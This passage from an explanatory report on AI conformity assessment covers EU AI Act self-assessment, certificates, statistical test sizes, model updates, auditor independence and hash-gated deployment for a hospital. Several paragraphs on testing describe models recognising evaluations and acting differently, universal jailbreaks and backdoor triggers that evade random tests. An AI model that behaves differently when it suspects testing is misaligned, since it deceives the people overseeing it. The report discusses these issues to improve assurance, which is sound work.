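The argument against self-assessment is that Annex III includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, welfare benefits or asylum, yet the provider chooses the tests, judges the results and decides whether later changes are significant. The provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk if the system meets certain conditions in Article 6(3). It must then document its reasoning and register the system, but the 2026 amendments removed the summary of that reasoning from the public register. Authorities can still request the full documentation.

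Recruitment tools only partly meet Carnahan and Phelps's criteria for relying on a supplier's own declaration. A bad tool could do real harm, which counts against a declaration, but the Act provides for penalties and recalls, which count in favour. However, a recall does not give a rejected nurse the job, and penalties deter providers only if somebody discovers the problem. Rejected applicants rarely see how the tool scored anyone else, so discovering problems would depend heavily on inspections by the authorities.

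The Act also ties outside assessment only loosely to risk. At present, the provider of the camera system would need a notified body largely because the relevant standards are unfinished. Once the Commission has cited a full set of standards and the provider applies them, the provider can assess the system without a notified body, even though the risk of misidentifying a patient may be no lower.

A shortage of assessors is a good reason to start with self-assessment, but a weaker reason to keep it permanently. Nobody can yet compare the results of the two procedures, because the requirements do not apply until December 2027. If inspections after that date find many faulty declarations, the Commission could require a notified body to test only whether a recruitment tool treats groups of applicants differently, and let the provider keep assessing its own quality management system. This would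 take much less of the assessors' time than putting every tool through the whole of Annex VII, and would give the hospital independent evidence on the question where the provider has most reason to want a good result.

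## What can a certificate establish about a system that learns and changes?

The hospital's scheduling vendor might advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the assessment covers the vendor's management system, so the certificate does not cover the no-show model the hospital wants to buy.

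### A certified company and a certified system

An auditor of a management system looks for evidence that the vendor identifies risks, puts someone in charge of them, tests its models and acts on the results. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires a fairness test before each release and lets the head of product decide how large a gap is acceptable. The test shows that the model double-books patients from one district twice as often as other patients. The head of product accepts the gap and files the decision. The vendor has followed its procedure, so the auditor may have no grounds to object. An assessor who checked the gap against a written limit would have failed the model.

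A well-run vendor should catch more faults than a careless one, so it is reasonable for a hospital to ask for the certificate. But the auditor visits too rarely to follow individual models. Certificates from the certification body SQS last three years, with a surveillance audit every year (SQS, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*). A vendor that retrains its model monthly would release 12 versions between audits.

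ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation select from a list of controls. EN 18286, the quality management standard written for the AI Act, cannot leave such choices to the provider, according to adamleonsmith's post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Both standards cover only procedures.

### A trial on an emotion recogniser

Product assessment needs requirements for the system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) describes an assessment of a system that reads emotions from faces. The system controls RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, captured by a webcam. The researchers had already assessed the original software but could only record its failings, because nobody maintained it any more. This time they rebuilt the model so that they could fix the problems they found.

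The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area, the assessor collects documents and test results and uses them to argue that the system is good enough. The researchers covered only reliability and fairness, and lacked the time for other areas that carried the same level of risk.

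The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy. Further testing revealed a fault that this figure had hidden: the model gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, when a blind guess among four emotions would be 25%. The images also had no labels for age, gender or race, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across these groups. The researchers added the labels using software that estimates them from the face. They also enlarged the model from about 1,700 weights to more than 300,000, added another image collection and retrained it.

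| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Gap between men and women | Not measured | 3.56 points |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.61% |

The improved model passed on both reliability and fairness. The minimum accuracy was 60%, so a model that misread two in five faces could also have passed. The rise in confidence may not be an improvement. If 78.7% is the average confidence across all the model's answers, it now exceeds the model's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

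Autischer and colleagues also judged the gaps between groups acceptable in every category, although the model scored above 68% for everyone under 70 and lower for older people. They accepted this gap because they had found no more pictures of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. That is defensible for an art installation, and they say the gap would have to close before the system could pass elsewhere. A hospital that wanted to detect distress in elderly patients could not rely on this result.

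The assessment has no legal standing under the AI Act, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it does not replace the Act's own procedure. Emotion recognition is on the Act's biometrics list and the technical standards are unfinished, so a commercial provider would still need a notified body. The trial supports testing more strongly than self-certification, because the problem with the model's confidence was not apparent from its original documentation.

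### How many tests are enough?

A tester can check a 60% accuracy requirement with a modest number of cases. Rare failures take far more. Suppose the hospital wants its chatbot to give dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers, and the vendor runs *n* tests without a single failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

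(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The vendor therefore needs about 300,000 tests with no failures to support a rate below 1 in 100,000.

Medical device makers already use this calculation to check automated inspection on their production lines. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) gives the usual target for high-risk inspections as 95% confidence that the system catches 99% of defects. Under the formula, the system meets that target if it is tested on 299 defective items and misses none. The hospital's target is a thousand times stricter and takes about a thousand times as many tests.

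The 95% means that a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 or worse would pass all 300,000 tests at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this chatbot is good enough, which also depends on how good such chatbots usually are. If the vendor allows for one failure, the number of tests rises to about 474,000. Repairing the fault instead changes the chatbot, so the vendor must start the tests again.

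Somebody also has to judge the answers. A nurse who spent 20 seconds on each would need nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a working year. Another language model could judge them much faster, but if it missed half of the dangerous answers, the bound would double to 2 in 100,000.

### When the calculation misleads

The tests may not be independent. A vendor can easily produce 300,000 questions by rewording 3,000 questions 100 times each. If versions of the same question tend to pass or fail together, the vendor effectively has only 3,000 tests, which support a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000.

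Patients may also use the chatbot in ways that the tests did not cover. Suppose 5% of patients write in languages that the tests left out, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 in 100 of those answers. Even if every other answer is safe, the overall rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit. Patients' questions can also change after the tests, for example during an outbreak of a new illness.

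A chatbot might fail on only one random question in a million, but an attacker who finds that question can send it repeatedly. Backdoors are an extreme case, because random tests will almost never contain the trigger. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a more suitable measure, the time skilled attackers take to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A certificate could state a time like this for attacks, alongside a failure rate for ordinary use.

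Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the same happened in the chatbot's tests and the hospital excluded those runs, only 12,000 of the 300,000 would remain, which would support a rate of about 1 in 4,000.

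Discarding every result where the model suspected a test may be too harsh, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of which way the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. The problem should be smaller for a hospital chatbot than for an agent in an elaborate invented scenario, because the vendor can test the chatbot on real questions from past patients, which give it few clues that it is being tested.

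### Is it still the certified system?

Even a perfect set of tests covers only one version of the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that any update, retraining or new tool can invalidate earlier evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), discussing robots, notes that this can happen without any visible failure.

The recruitment tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs might use a language model that another company hosts. The need for a new assessment often depends on whether an unplanned change affects compliance, which the provider may not be able to tell until it has run some tests.

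| Change | What an AIBOM would probably show | Earlier results in doubt | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on last year's applications | A new hash for the weights | All of them | All the tests again, with results for each group |
| A new line in the system prompt asking for "energetic" candidates | Nothing | All rankings, because the prompt accompanies every application | Both versions on the same applications, compared by age |
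| A tool that looks applicants up online | A new component | Privacy, security and any ranking that uses the tool | Tests of the tool and of rankings made with it |
| A silent update to the hosted model | Nothing | All of them | A fixed set of applications every day, and all the tests again if the scores move |

The hash of a model's weights is a poor guide to how much a hiring system's rankings have changed. A new prompt can change the rankings without changing the hash, while a short round of fine-tuning might change the hash but hardly any rankings. An unannounced model update is the hardest change to deal with because the provider doesn't know that it has anything to assess. The provider's declaration of conformity still names the right product, although nobody has tested the model that now ranks the applicants.

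An update can change many of a system's decisions without changing its average score. Two versions of a tool that sorts applicants into suitable and unsuitable can each be right about 90% of them and still disagree about as many as 20%. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses how this affects users. A recruiter who learned that the old version undervalued experience on night shifts may keep correcting for it after an update has removed the fault. The paper proposes thresholds, so that a recruiter hears about a change only if it is large enough to affect how far to rely on the tool. Users notified of every update would soon stop reading the notices.

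Providers also need to decide what counts as a change. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for the provider of a tool like this one, including how the provider distinguishes relevant changes from minor ones and what it records about each. A provider that answers these questions before the first sale will find it harder to call an inconvenient change minor later.

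### Identity over time

Under the AI Act, an updated system must count either as the one that passed the assessment or as a new one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) relates this to the old philosophical question of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced.

His example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness by age, and starts giving doctors explanations of the results. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same, but many of the doctors think it has become a different system and needs a full reassessment.

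Ferrario would compare the system's function, "trustworthiness profile" and "trustworthiness level" at the two dates. The function here is sorting patients by priority. The profile is the list of requirements the system has to meet in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explanations, and the level is a score for how well it meets them overall. If all three are the same, the system is the same, even if its weights have changed. In the example, the fairness rules and the explanations changed the profile, and the retraining suggests that the level had dropped. Ferrario concludes that, unless the provider planned for all this in advance, the original system no longer exists and the doctors are right.

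He divides the score into a few broad bands so that the system should be reassessed when its score falls into a lower band, not after every small fluctuation. The bands would be easy to apply to the recruitment tool. It would still count as the same tool after a prompt change that left every measured result in the same band. A silent update that moved its score into a lower band would make it a different tool, even though the provider had done nothing.

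The overall score is the weakest part of the proposal. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one quality may be tolerable if the others stay high, and says that the weight of each quality depends on the designer and the setting. But the AI Act doesn't let a provider make up for unfair rankings with better accuracy, so a provider should set a minimum for each requirement as well as for the total. Taken literally, Ferrario's test would also treat a much better system as a new one, which would penalise improvements. A provider that compares each monthly version only with the previous one could also miss a slow decline, because a loss of half a point each month looks harmless but adds up to six points in a year. The provider should always compare new versions with the one that passed the assessment.

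The paper makes a conceptual argument, and Ferrario doesn't claim to have tested the method on real systems. The paper identifies a gap in the Act, which has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. The triage provider has sold its system to 12 institutions. If one of them finds a fault after local retraining, the authorities have to decide whether the other 11 must act on it too.

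### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices traditionally avoid the problem by freezing their software. Zanon Diaz and colleagues assume that a production-line inspection model never retrains while in use, and that any retraining leads to full revalidation. The validation evidence therefore always matches the model in use, but the model can't adapt, and the cost of revalidation discourages useful repairs.

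A change plan is a compromise. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the US version for medical software, the FDA's predetermined change control plan. The maker specifies the changes it expects to make and a protocol for making and checking them safely, then monitors the software's performance in real use. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes works similarly. A plan that covers the recruitment tool's monthly retraining would not allow the provider to add the tool that looks up applicants online.

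Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. Suppose a version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a provider submitted 12 such versions in a year, one a month, the chance that at least one would pass is 46% (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). A provider that keeps retraining until a version passes benefits from the same effect, so the plan should require it to report failed attempts. The plan should also require new test cases for each version, or the provider will gradually fit its model to the old ones. At the standard of 1 in 100,000, monthly testing would then require 3.6 million new cases a year.

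The plan is also difficult to write. Ferrario considers it practically impossible to anticipate every permissible change, particularly for generative AI. He warns that companies have a reason to exploit vague rules, since a new assessment is expensive and disrupts their business.

### Reassessing all the time

Other proposals replace the occasional large assessment with many small ones. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, each piece of evidence has a validity period. The organisation reviews the evidence when that period ends or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first. A new privacy setting in the recruitment tool might therefore prompt a review of the privacy evidence but not of the accuracy tests. The framework combines reviews on fixed dates with continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to make the system fail, and reassessment after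 particular events. Each organisation sets and justifies its own intervals, so a provider could choose very long ones.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly suggests using monitoring results in periodic reassessments instead of repeating the whole certification. It also calls for a clearer test of substantial modification, and proposes extending the EU's criterion for modified general-purpose models to cover changes in a system's behaviour. That criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The extension is essential because rewriting a system prompt can change behaviour without any training.

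Monitoring is slow to reveal rare failures. If the hospital's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day, the hospital needs 300 days without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the model behind the chatbot changes every month, no version runs long enough to support that claim. Some failures don't show up in monitoring at all. The hospital can see how its recruitment tool scores older and younger applicants, but it will rarely learn whether a nurse it rejected would have been good at the job.

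The provider also has to keep paying for testers and test cases, and the hospital has to supply data and read the notices. Someone must decide what to do when the evidence expires. If that happens halfway through a recruitment round, the hospital can rank the remaining applicants by hand, keep using the tool with expired evidence, or return to an earlier version if the company that hosts the model still offers it.

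## Are there assessors competent and independent enough to do this?

An assessment is worth paying for only if the assessor can test the system properly and has no reason to hide a bad result. In most industries, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, so a strict assessor can lose clients to a lenient one. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

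### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could cause serious pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler gases, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certification.

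Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to the new arrangement for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
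| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Who rechecked the readings | Nobody, as far as the auditors knew | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors under the usual system probably did not take all the readings they reported.

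Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had reported 73% as just under the limit, but the colleges found that only 19% were. Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the plant was not their customer, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

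Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties. Few plants went from breaking the limit to meeting it. The size of the average drop depends partly on several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

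The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got all of them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Rechecks are a weak deterrent if a plant can reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the work.

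### The breast implants that passed inspection

An honest assessor can also miss a fraud by examining the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants in several European countries. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017).

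PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed in 2012 and asked the German courts for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP was not using medical-grade silicone (Taylor Wessing, 2017). A German appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland's regular, announced inspections were enough when nothing suggested improper practices, and that notified bodies do not exist to protect patients.

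In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the last point, ruling that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the device. But Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* explains that these bodies had no general duty to visit without warning, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. They had to act only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply, so a manufacturer that hides the evidence well may never trigger that duty.

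The Court left national courts to decide whether a notified body must compensate patients, and the early rulings conflicted. According to The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts had found no liability.

### Could AI assessments meet the same conditions?

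The two cases suggest that assessments are more reliable when the company doesn't choose or pay the assessor, someone rechecks the results, the assessor can arrive unannounced and see the underlying records, and assessors face consequences for careless work.

Assessors of AI systems could fairly easily be paid by someone other than the provider they are assessing. A regulator could charge every provider of recruitment tools a fee and pay the assessors from a common fund. A group of hospitals could act without waiting for a regulator, by sharing the cost of hiring an assessor for a tool they all want to buy. The provider would still control access to the training data, so the hospitals would have to make the assessor's access a condition of purchase.

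Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of assessors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Few people have the skills to audit AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). If only two firms can test a facial recognition camera system, choosing between them at random offers little protection, particularly if both hope to sell the provider other services. The AI Act lets a provider choose its own notified body instead of assigning one at random.

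Rechecking should be easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can repeat a test on an exact copy of the model without travelling to a site where conditions may have changed. If the first assessor reported three dangerous answers in 10,000 and the second team finds 60, the regulator has reason to question the first assessor. This works only for results on which two honest assessors should agree. They could reasonably disagree about whether a recruiter has enough time to review rejected applications, and a bonus for matching the second opinion would then reward conformity.

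How well rechecking works also depends on the number of assessments. A regulator that rechecks a fifth of several hundred reports will soon notice a dishonest auditing firm. If there were only ten developers, each audited once a year, the regulator would recheck only two reports a year, and it would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit.

Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their filters for the day. An AI model may also behave differently for a tester. Krywko describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An assessor can reduce this problem by testing unannounced, through an ordinary customer account that the provider cannot distinguish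 from the rest.

However, nobody can inspect training records through a customer account. These records are the nearest equivalent of PIP's invoices, because they can show that a provider used different data from what it described. The AI Act improves on the rules in the PIP case by giving notified bodies the power to see training data and run their own tests, but it does not require their periodic audits to be unannounced.

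Liability gives an assessor a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer otherwise. It matters most if the provider has gone bankrupt, as PIP had. The AI Act generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but that doesn't settle when a patient or a rejected job applicant can claim. A firm that had to pay for every failure of a system it passed might refuse to assess AI at all, because even thorough testing misses rare failures. It would be fairer to hold assessors liable for skipping a check they had promised or ignoring evidence they had.

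### How many assessors are there?

To become a notified body, a company must satisfy a national authority that it is competent and independent. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Notification*.

Few bodies had been designated to assess AI systems by early 2026. Standard Intelligence's *Notified bodies*, a compliance guide, puts the total at "only a small number" and adds that several member states had not yet set up the authority that designates them. The Commission's NANDO database lists each designated body, so a provider can check whether any of them covers its kind of system.

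In October 2025 the association of medical device notified bodies warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The 2026 amendments relieved some of the pressure by postponing the deadlines and temporarily letting existing product assessors work on AI. But a body long experienced with infusion pumps may have nobody who can tell whether a dosing model will work on patients unlike those in its training data.

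*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements assessment bodies must meet. An expert in auditing quality systems is not necessarily competent to test a model, and the camera system's assessment needs both skills.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers. A hospital looking at its scheduling vendor's certificate should ask whether an accreditation body has checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006. An unaccredited firm could have issued the certificate after a few days' work by someone who has never trained a model.

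Accreditation deals better with competence than with independence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes a certifier's income from its clients as a potential threat to impartiality and requires certifiers to manage it, but clients still pay their certifiers. In Gujarat, too, auditors were certified and there were formal safeguards, yet much of what the auditors reported was false.

### Annual audits in Illinois

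The shortage is worse for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of them. The law, SB 315, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026).

Each of these large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in safety. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. The auditor may not have a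 financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report go to the public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

Access to unredacted documents would have helped in the PIP case, but the auditor checks only whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, especially the rules on the developer's published framework for managing catastrophic risks. Like a management system certificate, even an excellent audit report would not show that the model works well for the hospital. A framework with weak commitments is also easier to comply with than a strict one.

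The developer chooses its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat chose theirs. The ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but next year's contract could be worth more than the shares. Illinois could reduce this risk by having a second team repeat part of each audit and letting the attorney general see both sets of results.

### Levels of assurance

An audit can range from a week of querying a public API to months of work inside the company. Brundage (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the difference. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to the model, while Level 4 would provide what The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes as "treaty-grade" assurance. Brundage recommends Level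 1 as the baseline and Level 2 as a near-term goal.

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. The donations suggest that some people inside those companies want more outside scrutiny, but AVERI aims to hold the companies to account, so it will have to be careful about how much money it takes from their staff.

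Levels would help the hospital for the same reason it needs to know whether a certificate covers a product or a company. But somebody still has to define what a good audit at each level involves. Krywko found in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for specifying how federal law should override state law in much more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions the plan depends on.

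### Amodei's proposal for outside testing

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the Illinois law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines federal legislation based on five principles (Amodei, 2026). Two of the principles concern outside assessors.

Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process". The power to block matters because accurate reports change little if nobody acts on them. Plants in Gujarat had reason to clean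 up because the regulator punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants.

Each frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Embedding evaluators answers one of Chiodo's main complaints, that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to question can't get anything done. But he also expects people who share a desk and Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

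The Gujarat results give some reason to think that pay and rechecks can counteract such ties, but an auditor who visits a textile plant three times a year is much less likely to make friends there than an assessor posted to an AI company. It would help to keep postings short, pay assessors from a public fund, and bar them from taking a job at the company soon afterwards. The job restriction would be expensive, because AI companies are the obvious next employers for anyone qualified to evaluate them.

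Publication is also disputed. In September Amodei said that Anthropic's evaluators could publish their findings, but that the company could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strict, since a report on how to get around a model's safeguards could do harm. A better rule would be to give the full report to a regulator, who could overrule the company's redactions.

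### Would the companies capture their regulator?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Large companies can afford testing and lawyers that would put a small competitor out of business. In October Sacks had criticised a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier. He argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

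Some supporters of regulation share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sacks makes a good point that ordinary companies reach fixed computing thresholds as computing gets cheaper. The Illinois law offers one solution by exempting start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue from the audit, however large their models are. The drawback is that this also exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model.

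Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei replies that the country needs both, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the safety rules, but that liability alone will not ensure safety. The PIP case supports his reply, because the manufacturer was legally responsible for its implants but had no money by the time patients sued.

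Amodei also argues that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector could put the public at risk. This supports compulsory rules but doesn't settle who writes the tests. If only the developers employ people who understand the models, a new agency will have to borrow their staff and methods, and may come to share their view of what counts as safe.

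The UK AI Security Institute offers a partial alternative. It is a government body with its own technical staff and taxpayer funding, so a developer that dislikes its findings cannot hire a more lenient assessor in its place. It still relies largely on developers to give it access to models before release. A law like the one Amodei proposes could make that access compulsory, but few other governments have a comparable team to use it.

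## How would the three tools work together on one system?

Suppose the hospital's heart clinic receives 400 referral letters a week from family doctors. A consultant reads each one and marks it urgent, soon or routine. The hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that reads the letters and suggests a mark. The supplier built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model on past letters. If the assistant marks an urgent letter as routine, a patient could wait three months for an appointment they need this week.

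The hospital can connect the three tools if the inventory, the access rule and the assessment all identify the assistant by the same hash.

### Buying the assistant

The supplier signs a manifest of every file that shapes the assistant's answers, including the weights, the system prompt and the written criteria for each mark. The manifest's hash, say 7c1e, identifies the release. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar manifest for a funding agency, with hashes for the model, the software that runs it, the prompt template and the scoring rubric. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs the manifest and puts it in a public log, so that nobody can change the rules later unnoticed.

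The supplier's AIBOM lists release 7c1e and the base model, datasets and libraries behind it. An assessor then tests 7c1e on past letters that consultants have marked. (In the EU the assistant would probably count as a medical device, so the assessor would usually be a notified body.) If one letter in 20 is urgent, the assessor needs 6,000 letters to get 300 urgent ones. If the assistant missed none of those 300, the result would support a miss rate below about 1%. The assessor signs a result that gives the release's hash, the tests, the kinds of letters they covered and an expiry date.

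The hospital puts a gateway between the referral inbox and the assistant's server. Before any letters pass, the server has to show which release it loaded, using a signed report from trusted hardware. The policy decision point checks that the assessment is still in force and that three values match:

hash the server reports = hash in the AIBOM = hash in the assessment result

If they do, the server may read referral letters and write suggested marks, but it can't open the rest of a patient's record.

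*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest working example. The auditor and the provider put their tests and model, respectively, into a trusted execution environment, so neither side sees the other's material. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the tests. Under the protocol, a server that later loads a model with a different hash shuts down before answering any queries.

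Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, nearly 50 times the $0.12 it cost on an unprotected graphics processor. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure leaves out the cost of the protection.) They expect protected graphics processors to cut the overhead to about five times. Even the prototype's price might be acceptable for the heart clinic, since 400 letters a week of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $23 and take 60 hours to process. Quality is a bigger worry, because the model had to be compressed to fit and scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. If the hospital ran the full model, it would need test results for that version.

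### Replacing the base model

Six months later, the supplier switches to another developer's base model because it is cheaper to run. The supplier repeats the fine-tuning on the same letters and issues a new release, b904, with a new AIBOM.

The hospital's software compares the two AIBOMs and finds that the libraries and fine-tuning data are the same but the base model and the weights are different. If only a logging library had changed, a security check might have been enough. A new base model puts all the earlier test results in doubt, so the software opens a clinical review and sends the assessor both AIBOMs with the differences marked.

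A server loads b904 and requests letters. The decision point denies the request because the AIBOM lists b904 but the assessment names 7c1e. The old release keeps working. The hospital also needs a plan for days when no approved release is available, because blocking the assistant protects patients only if consultants go back to reading the letters themselves.

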